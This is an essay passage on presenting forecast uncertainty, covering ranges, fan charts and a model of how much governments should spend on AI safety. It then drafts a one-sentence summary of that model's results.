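Ranges also let people pick the end they like. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues studied this in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), using politically charged subjects such as climate change. Readers who saw only the two ends of a range tended to assume that the values that suited their views were more likely. Telling them which values were actually more likely reduced the effect. "Between 1-8% of GDP" gives only the two ends, so supporters and sceptics of AI safety can each quote the end they prefer without learning that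 a third of the draws are at zero.

But readers may ignore a full distribution. For years the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which bands of colour show how likely each outcome is. In his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the charts, partly because the public paid them little attention.

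Manski is right about the bare point estimate, and his critics are right about the bare range. Jones's paper contains the full distribution, yet most people who cited it took a single phrase from the abstract or the conclusion. A summary therefore has to be short enough to quote whole, with the share of zeros in the same sentence as the mean. It should open with the decision rule, because without one a reader can't tell whether the mean or the median is the number to act on. For Jones's model it could read:

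In the model, a government maximises expected welfare by spending nothing extra on AI safety if the baseline risk is assumed to lie between 0 and 2%, and about 4% of GDP a year if it is assumed to lie between 0 and 10%. The upper limit of this range affects the result more than any other input. These figures correct a units mismatch that inflated the published budgets. Across ten million runs, the published budgets had a mean of 8.1% of GDP and a median of 6.4%, and 33% of them were zero. The model leaves out other countries' responses, the option of slowing AI, and any link between the size of the risk and how effective spending is.
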